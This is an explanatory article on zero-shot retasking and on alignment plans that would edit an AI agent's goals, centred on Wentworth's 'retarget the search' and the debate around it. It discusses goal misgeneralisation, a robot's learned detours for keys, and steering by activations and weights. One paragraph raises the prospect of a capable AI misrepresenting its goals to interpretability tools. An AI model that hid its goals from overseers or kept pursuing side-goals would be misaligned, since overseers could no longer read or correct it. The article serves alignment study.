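# Zero-shot retasking and plans to align agents by editing their goals

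## Changing an agent's instructions and changing its goals

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. Some agents take their goal as part of their input, and some of those can pursue a goal that never came up in their training, without further learning. This ability is called zero-shot retasking. It matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some alignment plans assume that an agent's goal is a part that somebody could find and replace. The most direct of these is John Wentworth's plan to "retarget the search", from the 2022 essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Being easy to retask is a different property from having a replaceable goal, though the two may look alike, and it is an open question how far one is evidence for the other.

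### Where an agent's goal comes in

Most of the agents in question learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes the usual setup. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's job is to find the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and the network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine the result. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the agent acts on its weights and input alone, without needing further reward.

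A warehouse robot's state might consist of its position and camera input, and its actions of wheel and gripper movements. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right shelf and a small penalty for each second it takes. If the right shelf is always shelf 17, the robot learns only to drive to shelf 17. To train it to reach other shelves, engineers can add an input g, the coordinates of the target shelf, and vary g during training, rewarding the robot for reaching whichever shelf g specifies. The result is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which chooses action a based on the state s and a supplied goal g.

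*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how agents learn over several time scales, traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and by Schaul and colleagues in 2015. Formally, a goal consists of the vector g, a reward function that scores states for that goal, and a continuation function that sets the goal's time scale. Only g goes into the robot's policy. Training used the reward function for shelf 17 to adjust the weights, and the finished robot never receives that function.

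The shelf coordinates are the robot's goal input, the part of an agent's input that specifies what to do now. For other agents, the goal input can be a picture of a target state, a description of a reward function, a vector of numbers that encodes a task, or an instruction in plain English.

In zero-shot retasking, someone changes an agent's goal input to a goal outside the training set, and the agent pursues the new goal competently with its weights fixed and no further learning. Suppose the robot's training orders covered shelves 1 to 40. It has often driven through the aisle that holds shelf 41, but no order ever sent it to that shelf. When a clerk enters the coordinates of shelf 41, the robot drives straight there.

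Retasking changes an agent's goal, not its environment. Jeen illustrates the difference with a smart thermostat that has learned to hold a house at 22°C. If it is then told to hold the house at 18°C, it faces a new task. If it moves to an office building and the target stays at 22°C, the task is the same but the building's physics differ. Sending the robot to shelf 17 in an unfamiliar warehouse would test how it handles a new environment.

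How much the agent may compute after the order arrives is less settled. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out fine-tuning, which is further training on the new task. They also rule out explicit planning, because a planner uses a world model (its knowledge of how states follow from states and actions) to put together behaviour that the agent had not already learned. They propose a strict standard called "instant extraction", under which the computation needed to obtain a policy for a new task must not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. They concede that some methods the field accepts as zero-shot fail this standard. Zero-shot retasking is a looser notion that excludes only learning. It includes both a robot that works out a route to shelf 41 when the order comes in and one that reacts, turn by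 turn, to the coordinates, though the two may have very little in common internally.

### Four ways to change what the robot does

Entering new coordinates is the easiest way to change the robot's behaviour. The three other ways differ in what they change and in who can use them.

| | What changes | What stays fixed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the goal input | The goal g that the policy reads | Every weight | Anyone who can send the robot an order |
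| Altering activations | The network's intermediate values while it runs | The weights and the goal input | Whoever runs the network and can reach its internals |
| Altering chosen weights | A small, selected set of weights | The other weights and the goal input | Whoever holds the weights and has worked out which ones matter |
| Retraining | Potentially every weight | Usually the network's layout | Whoever holds the weights and has data or a practice environment, a training signal and computing power |

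Researchers who steer language models make much the same distinctions. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a software toolkit for steering, writes p_θ(x) for a model with weights θ and input x. Changing the input gives p_θ(σ(x)), which keeps the weights, while changing the model itself gives p_θ′(x), which keeps the prompt. In the robot example, the clerk replaces π_θ(a | s, g) with π_θ(a | s, g′) and doesn't need to know anything about the network.

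Activations are the intermediate values that a network recomputes at every step. According to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a common way to alter them starts with examples that show a behaviour and examples that show its opposite. The researcher averages the activations over each group, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference back at chosen layers while the model runs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used this method at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to bring out particular personas. The method doesn't change the weights, so the effect lasts only while the difference is being added.

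The method also works on robots to some extent. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) studied networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movement. Activating a few neurons associated with ideas such as "up" and "slow" changed the height and speed of a robot's movements, in simulation and on a real arm. These results show that the technique can change how a robot moves, but they are weaker evidence that it could change what the robot is trying to achieve.

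An edit to selected weights persists without further intervention. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering direction of the kind just described into small edits to individual attention heads and neurons in a language model. The hard part is knowing which ones to edit.

Retraining needs no such knowledge. The engineer sets up a reward or a set of examples, and the training algorithm finds the changes, so nobody chooses which weights change. A retraining run meant to improve the robot's cornering might also disrupt its routes, or leave some unwanted tendency in place because it never appeared in the practice runs.

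*From Weights to Activations* (2026) compares a model's weights to a landscape of possible behaviour, in which the input sets the model's starting point. Steering pushes the model off its path, while fine-tuning reshapes the landscape. Goal editing means changing what an agent pursues by altering its activations or weights rather than its input. The term includes retraining, but the alignment plans discussed here call for a more precise edit that changes the goal and nothing else.

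### The shelf and the keys

Suppose the robot learned a bad habit in training, when some shelves were in locked cages and keys lay on the floor. It was rewarded only for reaching the ordered shelf, but it succeeded more often when it was holding a key. The cages are now gone, but the robot still swerves to pick up every key it passes.

This has a precedent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent, from work by Langosco and colleagues, that learned to open chests with keys and came to pursue the keys as a goal as well as the chests.

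When the clerk changes the order from shelf 17 to shelf 41, the robot goes to shelf 41 as instructed but still collects keys on the way. Changing the shelf means evaluating the same function, π_θ, at a new value of g, so no choice of shelf removes the habit. Removing it requires a different function, one that makes no detours for any g and can still navigate the warehouse.

The clerk can't tell the robot to leave the keys alone, because the robot accepts only coordinates as goals. A robot that takes instructions in English might accept the order and obey it, which would be worth having. But its weights would be unchanged, and if someone forgot to include the order, the robot would start taking the keys again. Blocking the action has a similar limit. The steering toolkit includes output controls, which act on what leaves the model, and one of these could stop the gripper from closing on keys.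 The robot would then leave the keys on the floor but still swerve towards them.

The robot's pull towards keys is a learned motivation, meaning that training has stored in the weights a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes whatever the goal input is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in a similar, deliberately minimal sense, for a pattern of computation that favours actions predicted to lead to some outcome. The outcome can be as modest as a closing bracket in a piece of code. An AI can have motivations in this sense without any coherent long-term goal, and the essay does not claim that motivations exist as distinct mechanisms inside the network.

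Learned motivations are easiest to see in agents that have no goal input. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents saw only an image of the maze. Brown and Young then placed them in mazes with two objects, in pairings that training had never included, and counted which object each agent reached first. The agents chose consistently, although training had never rewarded consistent choices between such objects. When each object was given a single score for a particular agent, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects that agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting. The agents received no instructions, so this ranking must come from their weights. These were small networks in 8×8 mazes,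 and it is unclear how much carries over to larger systems.

A learned motivation may be a goal or only a habit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish goals by whether they combine with new knowledge about the world to guide behaviour. Psychologists test for this in animals with reward devaluation. They move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat soon stops running to the old spot, it was after the water, but if it keeps running there, it was following a habit. One could test the robot similarly by putting a key behind a partition that was absent in training. If the robot finds a new way round, it has something like a goal of holding keys. If it drives into the partition along its old route, it has a reflex triggered by the sight of a key.

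Even a genuine goal may be hard to edit. A goal is separable if someone could change it while leaving the agent's world knowledge and planning intact. Two robots could behave identically even though only one has a separable goal. The first has a map, a route-finder and a small block of values that ranks outcomes, including those involving keys. An engineer can end its detours by overwriting the value for keys, without changing the map. The second robot learned routes that all bend towards places where keys tend to lie, and the same weights hold its driving skill and its liking for keys, so it has no separate entry to overwrite. The shelf coordinates are easy to change in both robots because the engineers built an input for them, but they built none for the liking for keys.

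### Inner and outer alignment

Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing the right objective, from inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms but defined inner alignment more narrowly. It applied the term to trained networks that themselves search for outputs that score well on some internal objective, and inner alignment meant closing the gap between that objective and the one that training rewarded. In the paper's account, whether a network runs such a search depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, since a bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without optimising anything.

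In an outer failure, a system learns to earn its reward, but the reward doesn't match what its designers wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a system whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, and it learned to turn the brick on end and let it fall.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) links goal misgeneralisation to inner misalignment and stresses that it can occur even when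 developers specify their goal perfectly.

The key example shows the same kind of failure as the coin example. The engineers wanted the warehouse robot to reach the ordered shelf and rewarded exactly that, but it also learned to pursue keys. If they had also rewarded it for each key, the same behaviour would have been an outer alignment failure, and the fix would have started with the reward.

It is unclear whether success at sending the robot to shelf 41 is a reason to expect success at removing its pull towards keys, or at replacing a more capable agent's goals with better ones. An optimist could argue that an agent that can take up almost any goal on request must keep its goals separate from its knowledge and planning, so an editor could find those goals and change them. A sceptic could argue that a good response to new goal inputs shows that training taught the agent to use that input,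 but is little evidence about what other tendencies are in its weights.

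## Plans that need a goal component that can be swapped

Alignment researchers often remark that their elaborate training schemes would work much better with good interpretability tools, which show what a network computes by examining its weights and activations. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth made the optimistic case that with such tools, researchers could set an AI's goal directly and drop the schemes.

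### The plan, step by step

An AI that runs a whole warehouse, buying stock, scheduling robots and answering clerks, might come out of training with the goal of keeping as many robots moving as possible. Under Wentworth's plan, researchers would first look inside the network for its concept of what they want it to pursue. That could be human values, the user's intention, or corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. If they chose the clerks' intentions, the AI would probably have the concept already, because it needs one to interpret their requests. Next, the researchers would find the process that produces the AI's plans. They would then connect the two, by rewiring the planning process or setting its input, so that the AI plans for whatever the clerks intend. The AI would keep what it had learned about which suppliers deliver late and how to route forty robots at once,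 and use it for the new goal.

This works only if the AI has a usable concept of the target and plans with a search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth assumes both.

The concept half rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds trained in the same environment develop much the same internal concepts. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth illustrates it with gas in a box. The molecules collide so often that small uncertainties about their motion soon make everything unpredictable except a few totals, such as the energy. A human, an AI or an alien trying to predict the gas would therefore end up tracking the same totals. The example shows how convergence can happen, but clerks' intentions are very different from gas. Replying to Wentworth and Lorell's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), one commenter objected that concepts such as love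 and humour may depend on the architecture of human minds and come less naturally to an AI. In 2022, Wentworth guessed that user intention, or imitation of humans, would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than human values.

The planning half comes from Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training can produce networks that themselves search for good outputs. Wentworth also assumes that this search is general enough to work for goals other than the one the network learned.

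Wentworth claims that if both assumptions hold, the plan removes the inner alignment problem completely, because the researchers write in the objective themselves. They still have to choose a good target, so outer alignment remains unsolved. He counts the plan as real progress because he thinks other proposals tend to move the hard part around without eliminating it. He does not consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he would want a target that fails gracefully.

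He also has a fallback argument in case an assumption is false. Without shared concepts, interpretability might be hopeless, and many rival plans would fail too. A system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That second claim is uncertain, since an AI might do a lot of damage with only a large stock of learned routines. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who doubts that the systems that matter will contain such a search, made a more practical objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Retargeting doesn't help researchers until their tools can find both the concept and the search, while some rival schemes benefit even from weak tools. In debate, where AIs argue against each other, one AI could point to evidence that its opponent is thinking about pathogens, even if nobody knew how to locate a goal.

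### A goal goes in and a plan comes out

Many readers took "search" to mean generating possible plans and throwing out the bad ones, and they doubted that training would produce anything so inefficient. Wentworth answered with a second essay, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), which defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan.

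Someone planning a grocery trip usually works through constraints one at a time instead of comparing whole trips. If her week is full and there are shops everywhere, she finds a free hour first and then picks a nearby shop. When she remembers the frozen food, she moves the trip to a time when she is going straight home. Each constraint rules out many plans at once. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento and Portland, and can use straight-line distance to decide which to explore next. Straight-line distance is the solution to an easier version of the problem without obstacles, and it helps with most pairs of cities. Wentworth infers that such shortcuts depend mostly on the environment and little on the goal, and that a planner could therefore keep them when its goal changes. Shah and others dispute this.

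Wentworth's main reason to expect general-purpose search in trained systems is compactness. An AI that has to handle thousands of kinds of task could store a routine for each, or it could store one planner and feed it the task. The planner takes fewer parameters. That leaves the remaining parameters free to vary, so many more settings of the weights contain the planner, and training is more likely to land on one of them. Wentworth also argues that planning is recursive. To get to Seattle, a planner first has to get to Sacramento, which is another planning problem, so a planner that can call itself on any subproblem is far more useful than one with Seattle built in as its goal. Thane Ruthenis gave another reason in a comment. An agent in the real world keeps meeting situations it cannot have memorised, and if failure is fatal, only general problem-solvers survive. Wentworth agreed and said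 he had missed this.

Ivan Vendrov had argued earlier that training does not select for internal search. The essay made him substantially more inclined to expect it, but he rejected the compactness argument. He wrote that, on the standard account, training favours weights with small values, not short descriptions. He added that if only a small part of a network mattered to its performance, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two already implies a great deal of freedom in the weights, and that small weights and short descriptions may turn out to be roughly equivalent kinds of simplicity.

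Vendrov also thought that recursion favoured search only in networks that feed their results back into themselves. Transformers, the networks behind language models, do not do this internally. The objection is somewhat weaker now because current language-model agents write out intermediate steps and read them back, so a plan's subproblems can pass through the same network many times.

### The argument from human versatility

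Wentworth opens the second essay with the example of Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and setting moderation policies for the web forum LessWrong. Benito did most of these things only once, and he did them decently. Wentworth had already made the general point in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, where he wrote that people clearly contain a retargetable search process and that others retarget it all the time by giving them new tasks.

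This is a retasking argument. Nobody looked inside Benito's head. His employers changed his goal input, he pursued the new goals competently, and Wentworth inferred something about the machinery that made this possible. Spelled out, the route from Benito's job to an editable AI runs through four claims:

1. The system competently pursues many goals that others supply, including unfamiliar ones.
2. It does this with one planning process that takes the goal as an input.
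3. Something inside the system can set that input, so an editor could set it too.
4. A goal set there would govern the system's behaviour from then on.

Benito's record is good evidence that he can pursue many goals that he is given, and an AI's record on unfamiliar tasks can be equally good evidence about the AI. It is harder to show that he uses a single planner for all of them, because a large enough stock of routines would also look versatile. Benito had never practised most of these jobs as a whole, which counts against routines, although he had surely practised their parts, such as writing emails and comparing prices. Introspection also offers some support for a single planner. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* observed that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the plans they come up with are not much worse than the ones they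 make for their own goals. Human planning seems to work for goals that the planner doesn't share, at least over short periods.

Setting an agent's goal from inside is more plausible if the agent already sets its own subgoals. When Benito's employers ask him to house 13 people, he sets himself the subgoals of finding out who has spare rooms and then getting a phone number. If he pursues these with the same planner he uses for the original request, something in him already writes goals into that planner many times a day, and an editor would only have to imitate that operation. Wentworth specifies that the editor should change only the "outermost call", the goal at the top, and let the system set its own subgoals. An agent that handled every order by trained reaction, without setting subgoals, would give an editor no such place to write a goal.

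The hardest thing to show is that a goal written in at the top would last. Shah asked whether researchers who could read and edit an adult's brain could easily retarget that person. Wentworth answered that they basically could, but the result would be very different from a normal human. He conceded that most people act out of habit most of the time and hardly use their search process, whereas someone with a hardwired target would pursue it single-mindedly.

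The commenter who raised hypothetical goals had in mind an edit that would start a person reasoning as though they had a new goal, then prevent them from ever stopping. A second commenter tested the idea by imagining a clever person who lives alone on a well-stocked island for 50 years. An editor wants this person to spend much of that time on one hard problem in algebraic number theory. Making the person work on it for ten minutes seems feasible, given enough neuroscience, because people take up puzzles for ten minutes without any deep reason. Over 50 years, though, the person will wonder why they are doing this. An editor can't simply remove the capacity to wonder, because solving a hard problem also requires open-ended questioning about what to work on next. The commenter considered planting false memories of a reward, a special fascination with the problem, and even a religion built around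 it, and found serious flaws in each. Even so, after a few hours of trying, the commenter was somewhat more optimistic about lasting edits, at least towards well-defined research problems.

Benito's to-do list is evidence that he has a planner that can be given a goal for an afternoon or a month, but little evidence that he has a single master goal, stored in one place, that everything else serves. Wentworth's plan needs both, but the sceptical commenter expects the first human-level AIs to have diffuse, messy values, much as people do.

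### Building the goal slot in

Engineers could build a retargetable planner themselves instead of relying on training to produce one. Yann LeCun advocates such a design. In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) describes agents that use a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions and search for actions that accomplish a task within safety guardrails. In a Brown University (2026) report on the lecture, he warns that it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the results. According to his slides, the agentic systems of AMI Labs, a start-up where he is executive chairman, plan in this way.

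In symbols, let W be the world model, so that ŝₜ₊₁ = W(ŝₜ, aₜ) is the state it predicts after action aₜ. Let C_g be a cost function that is low when a predicted outcome satisfies the goal g. The agent then solves

minimise C_g(ŝ_T) over the actions a₀, …, a_T₋₁, subject to the guardrails.

An engineer can send such an agent to shelf 41 by replacing its cost function, without changing W or the search procedure, because the design keeps the goal separate from both. Engineers could also train W only on prediction. That training would never reward one outcome over another, so it would be less likely to give W a preference for keys. LeCun (2024) described the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

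This design makes the goal easy to replace, but the goal can still be hard to specify because C_g has to score the world model's internal representation of an outcome. Scoring "the robot is at shelf 41" is fairly simple. To score "the clerks have what they intended", someone must find the matching concept inside a learned model, which is also the first step of Wentworth's plan.

Another learned part can also sit between the order and the objective. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an earlier version of the design with six modules. The configurator module takes the task and sets up the world model, the cost and the module that proposes actions. If the configurator is itself a trained network, it could misread tasks in a consistent direction, and the agent would then plan correctly for the wrong cost.

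AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among the properties it wants its systems to have. The most capable agents today are language models, and their developers did not build a separate objective module into them.

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, modelled on how the human brain learns. In a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he pointed out that Wentworth's plan also suits agents whose programmers build the search in by hand. The agents he has in mind learn a world model and the value of the things in it. An editor could look through the world model and set the value of particular concepts to very high, very low or neutral. In a robot built this way, the editor would find the concept of a key and set its value to neutral.

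Both LeCun's and Byrnes's agents have a place for values by design, but in Byrnes's agents training fills it, so an editor has to overwrite whatever training left there. Byrnes listed several open problems. Someone has to decide what value to attach to which concepts. An agent's own intentions may be especially hard to identify, because researchers can't find them just by showing the agent an input and watching which neurons respond. Concepts also run into edge cases, because the agent keeps learning and may think of plans that lead to new situations. If the warehouse replaced its clerks with software, for instance, an agent that valued "what the clerks intend" would have to decide, without its editors' input, what that now meant.

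The last of these has become his main worry. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, Byrnes writes that planting good desires in an AI has "severe issues" that may or may not be solvable. After the editor plants the desires, the AI keeps learning and discovering new options, and everyone has to hope that its desires are still good much later. He also dislikes that the resulting motivation would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. His other approach is to design the reward from which such an AI would learn its desires, drawing on human social instincts, and he thinks its problems are at least as serious.

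### Leaving the network alone and fixing its input

Another plan uses retasking without inspecting or editing the network's internals. If an agent will pursue whatever its goal input specifies, its owners could choose one good goal, g*, and lock it in, so that the agent always acts on π_θ(a | s, g*). The agent would then treat everyday requests as observations, part of the state s, rather than as goals. For example, if g* is "do what the clerks intend", the robot responds to an order for shelf 41 by driving there because that is what the clerks currently want. A robot that accepts only coordinates as goals could not be given this g*, so the plan suits agents that take their goals in plain language or as descriptions of a reward function.

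This plan requires much less of researchers than Wentworth's. They don't have to locate a concept or a search process, and the agent can either plan or merely react, as long as it pursues g* competently. Results on zero-shot retasking are directly relevant to it, because no training programme could cover every situation in which clerks have intentions, and tests can measure how well the agent handles new ones.

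But fixing the goal input at g* would not stop the robot from pursuing keys, just as giving it a new shelf number would not. The plan therefore depends on the goal input determining everything important about what the agent pursues. Locking the goal permanently would also make a bad choice of g* harder to correct, so owners would probably want a way to unlock it.

### Timing, and Wentworth's current view

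Any plan that relies on reading an AI's goals faces the objection that a capable enough system might misrepresent them to the researchers' tools. In Wentworth's plan, researchers would retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still only partly formed, so that a misaligned system never had time to develop. This works only if the AI learns the concept the researchers want as a target before its planning becomes dangerous, which isn't guaranteed. Byrnes counts this early period among his open problems and suggests that a good sandbox, an isolated practice environment, might get an AI through it safely.

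Even with good timing, researchers need a reliable way to find the concept. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth considers retargeting a search with ROME, a technique that makes a small change to a language model's weights to alter a stored fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. He expects this to fail because the components that such methods pick out tend to represent several unrelated things at once. He thinks researchers assume that neurons, or directions in the activations, are a network's natural units of meaning, when they should discover what the units are. Other researchers have tried to find and edit goals in small trained agents.

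Wentworth and his collaborator Lorell restated their plan, which had hardly changed, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* on 31 December 2025. They want to understand agency and abstraction well enough to do interpretability that generalises robustly, then look through an AI's concepts for a good alignment target and retarget the search. They call this a median plan among many possible ones. They choose their research by asking what would block most of those plans, and their answer is natural abstraction.

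They spent most of 2023 and 2024 on "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of information that many parts of a system carry at once. For example, the energy of a whole gas can be roughly estimated from any small portion of it. They are now looking for what they call the next foothold, which might come from studying which summaries suit physical systems, or from training several different networks on real-world data and checking whether their internal representations converge. They consider the work on networks less well understood.

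Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the effort. One commenter on the update thought that Wentworth and Lorell had come to understand some toy cases a little better and had mistaken this for being close to a theory of concepts. The open problems Wentworth and Lorell list all concern abstraction. The plan still assumes, as it did in 2022, that trained systems contain a search that can be retargeted, and none of the listed problems addresses whether they do.

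## The case that obeying a new goal says little about learned motivation

Even if Wentworth is right that a trained AI contains a planner that accepts many goals, a sceptic can deny that the robot's trip to shelf 41 is much evidence about its liking for keys. A retasking test varies the goal input g and holds the weights θ fixed, so it compares π_θ(a | s, g) with π_θ(a | s, g′). An editing plan depends on how π_θ(a | s, g) compares with π_θ′(a | s, g), where θ′ is the edited weights. Trying more values of g never shows how the network behaves at θ′, so any conclusion about editing needs a further assumption about how the network works.

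That assumption matters because robots that behave identically can still react quite differently when an engineer alters their weights.

Animal psychology shows that behaviour alone can leave this kind of question open for decades. Seligman and Maier gave dogs shocks they could not stop, and the dogs later stayed put even when they could escape. For decades, researchers explained this by saying the dogs had learned to expect that nothing they did would help. On a rival explanation, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals that have control learn to suppress it. As Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, the two explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Amat and colleagues separated them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end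 their shocks. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but in a new escape task a day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. That result, obtained by intervening in the brain, fitted the default-passivity explanation.

### The key in numbers

Suppose the robot compares routes by what they are worth to it. Reaching the requested shelf is worth 10, each step costs 1, and training has left it with a value of 2 for each key. For an order g, a route scores

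10 × (1 if it reaches shelf g, otherwise 0) − steps + 2 × keys.

The order for shelf 41 offers two sensible routes.

| Route | Steps | Keys | Score if a key is worth 2 | Score if a key is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Past the key | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The robot takes the seven-step route, picks up the key and arrives at shelf 41. If a tester sends it to a hundred new shelves, it reaches all of them, and so does a robot that places no value on keys. Retasking changes which shelf earns the 10 but not the value of a key, because g appears only in the first term of the formula. A tester who only counted arrivals would miss the extra step, but could detect it by timing the trips and comparing them with the shortest routes.

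Counting how often the robot reaches the shelf doesn't even limit how much it might like keys. If a key were worth 50, the robot would collect every key it could find and then drive to the shelf, as long as it had time. Its liking for keys makes it fail an order only when it can't do both. Suppose the battery lasts eight steps, the shelf is six steps away, and a box of six keys is six steps in the other direction. With a key worth 2, the shelf scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the box scores 12 − 6 = 6, so the robot goes to the box. A tester who doesn't know about the keys has no reason to try that set-up. Leftover values of this kind do occur. In Brown and Young's mazes, what agents learned to value in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target, though those agents had no goal input.

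Schulz and Scheuber, who study whether AI agents can stand in for psychiatric patients, distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Success at a new shelf shows that the machine has an ability. They also distinguish what is in the context, the machine's current input, from what is in the weights. Starting with an empty context removes the order for shelf 41 but not the liking for keys, which is in the weights.

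Researchers disagree about how to attribute goals. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), some attribute a goal to a system whenever that helps predict its behaviour, while others look for a distinct state inside it. Both camps need some way to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a related distinction between behavioural flexibility, which is skill at getting round obstacles to an end, and internal coherence, which is having a stable end. Retasking measures flexibility, and a system that pursued a series of inconsistent goals, each of them well, would have plenty of flexibility but not much coherence.

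### What sends the planner its goals

Shah raised a version of this problem in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, describing two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. Both use A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial route first, guided by a heuristic, a rough estimate of the distance left.

One system uses a planner as a tool. The rest of the system works out useful subgoals, gives the planner a problem specification and a heuristic for each, and carries out the resulting plans. The other system consists entirely of a single search. Its weights encode a simplified representation of the world, a set of possible actions, a way to predict their effects and one goal function. Given an input, it searches for the best plan under that function and takes the first step.

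Successful retasking is evidence for the planner-as-tool system, because a system that is a single search for one objective can't take on a new goal unless its objective is to do whatever the order specifies. But Shah argued that in the planner-as-tool system, the main alignment work lies in the part that formulates the subgoals, and it isn't clear that retargeting would work there. In the warehouse, the part of the robot that turns "shelf 41" into a request for a route may also add "by way of the key". The planner would then correctly plan a route that goes past the key. An engineer who overwrote the planner's current target would fix only that trip, because the rest of the system would soon send the planner another request that included a key.

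Shah had assumed that the discussion was about the single search, because that system has an obvious internal objective that one could get wrong. Wentworth said he meant roughly the planner-as-tool system, with some changes. He expected the heuristics to come from inside the search or from a general-purpose library. He also expected the search to do much of the choosing of subgoals when it calls itself on smaller problems.

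This left Shah more confused about what retargeting would involve. He asked whether the proposal was to replace the part that sets the planner's goals with a fixed concept, such as "user intent". If an AI could survive that without being crippled, he asked, why had training not already done the same thing with a fixed concept of reward? Wentworth replied that the editor should replace only the "outermost call". For the robot, that would mean replacing the top-level request, which now amounts to "the ordered shelf, plus keys", and leaving it free to set its own subgoals, such as getting round a pallet or into aisle 6.

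Shah called this a plausible architecture for a trained system and saw no very strong reason for the plan to fail on it. One of his original objections was that search is too slow to compete with learned shortcuts, but he agreed that this did not clearly apply, because he had not been thinking about recursion. He still expected more problems to appear once somebody filled in the details, and he was unsure where in the system its concepts would be located. His main expectation remained that real systems would be closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a minor part.

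The two of them therefore agreed only that the plan might work if a system has one outermost call that governs everything below it. Retasking is poor evidence that a system is arranged like that, because a bundle of trained habits can also pass "shelf 41" to a planner when an order arrives.

A later commenter in the same thread raised a different problem, using the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If somebody asked it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, the search would carry over, but its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win would be no help, and it would have to recompute its table of solved endgames from scratch. Another participant largely accepted this but answered that such specialised systems would not be the general ones that pose most of the danger. The Stockfish example also limits what a retasking result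 can show. A robot that drives well to shelf 41 has shortcuts that work for shelves it never practised, but its record on shelves doesn't show whether those shortcuts would still help if an editor changed its goal to pursuing what the clerks intend.

### What hardwiring would do to a person

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether researchers with full access to an adult's brain could easily retarget that person. Shah doubted it, since he thinks search plays a minor part in humans as well. Wentworth thought they could, but conceded that the edited person would be single-minded in a way that normal humans are not.

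The concession helps the sceptic more than Wentworth seems to have noticed. An ordinary employee whose boss asks for housing for 13 people will find it, but will also go home for dinner, refuse to break into empty flats and lose interest once everyone has a bed. Someone with the same task hardwired would do none of those things, yet on the day of the request the two might produce the same list of addresses. The people who have done such jobs well took on the task temporarily while still caring about everything else, and none of them had their goals edited.

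Carlsmith argues in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* that much of what people do comes from local impulses and rules of thumb. People clearly also have something like a "goal-pursuing engine" that would serve any goal put into a "goal slot", since they can reason their way through new tasks and often do a decent job the first time. But someone passing a jar of cookies may grab one before deciding to, and a bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, even though those instincts would misfire in another market. Carlsmith expects AIs of around human level to stay somewhat messy in this way too, because pressure to work fast in a limited range of settings rewards such shortcuts. Changing the goal of a messy system might mean changing its tastes, habits and patterns of attention throughout.

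An agent can have both the ability to pursue new goals flexibly and a messy mix of learned motives, so evidence of that ability is not evidence that it lacks those motives.

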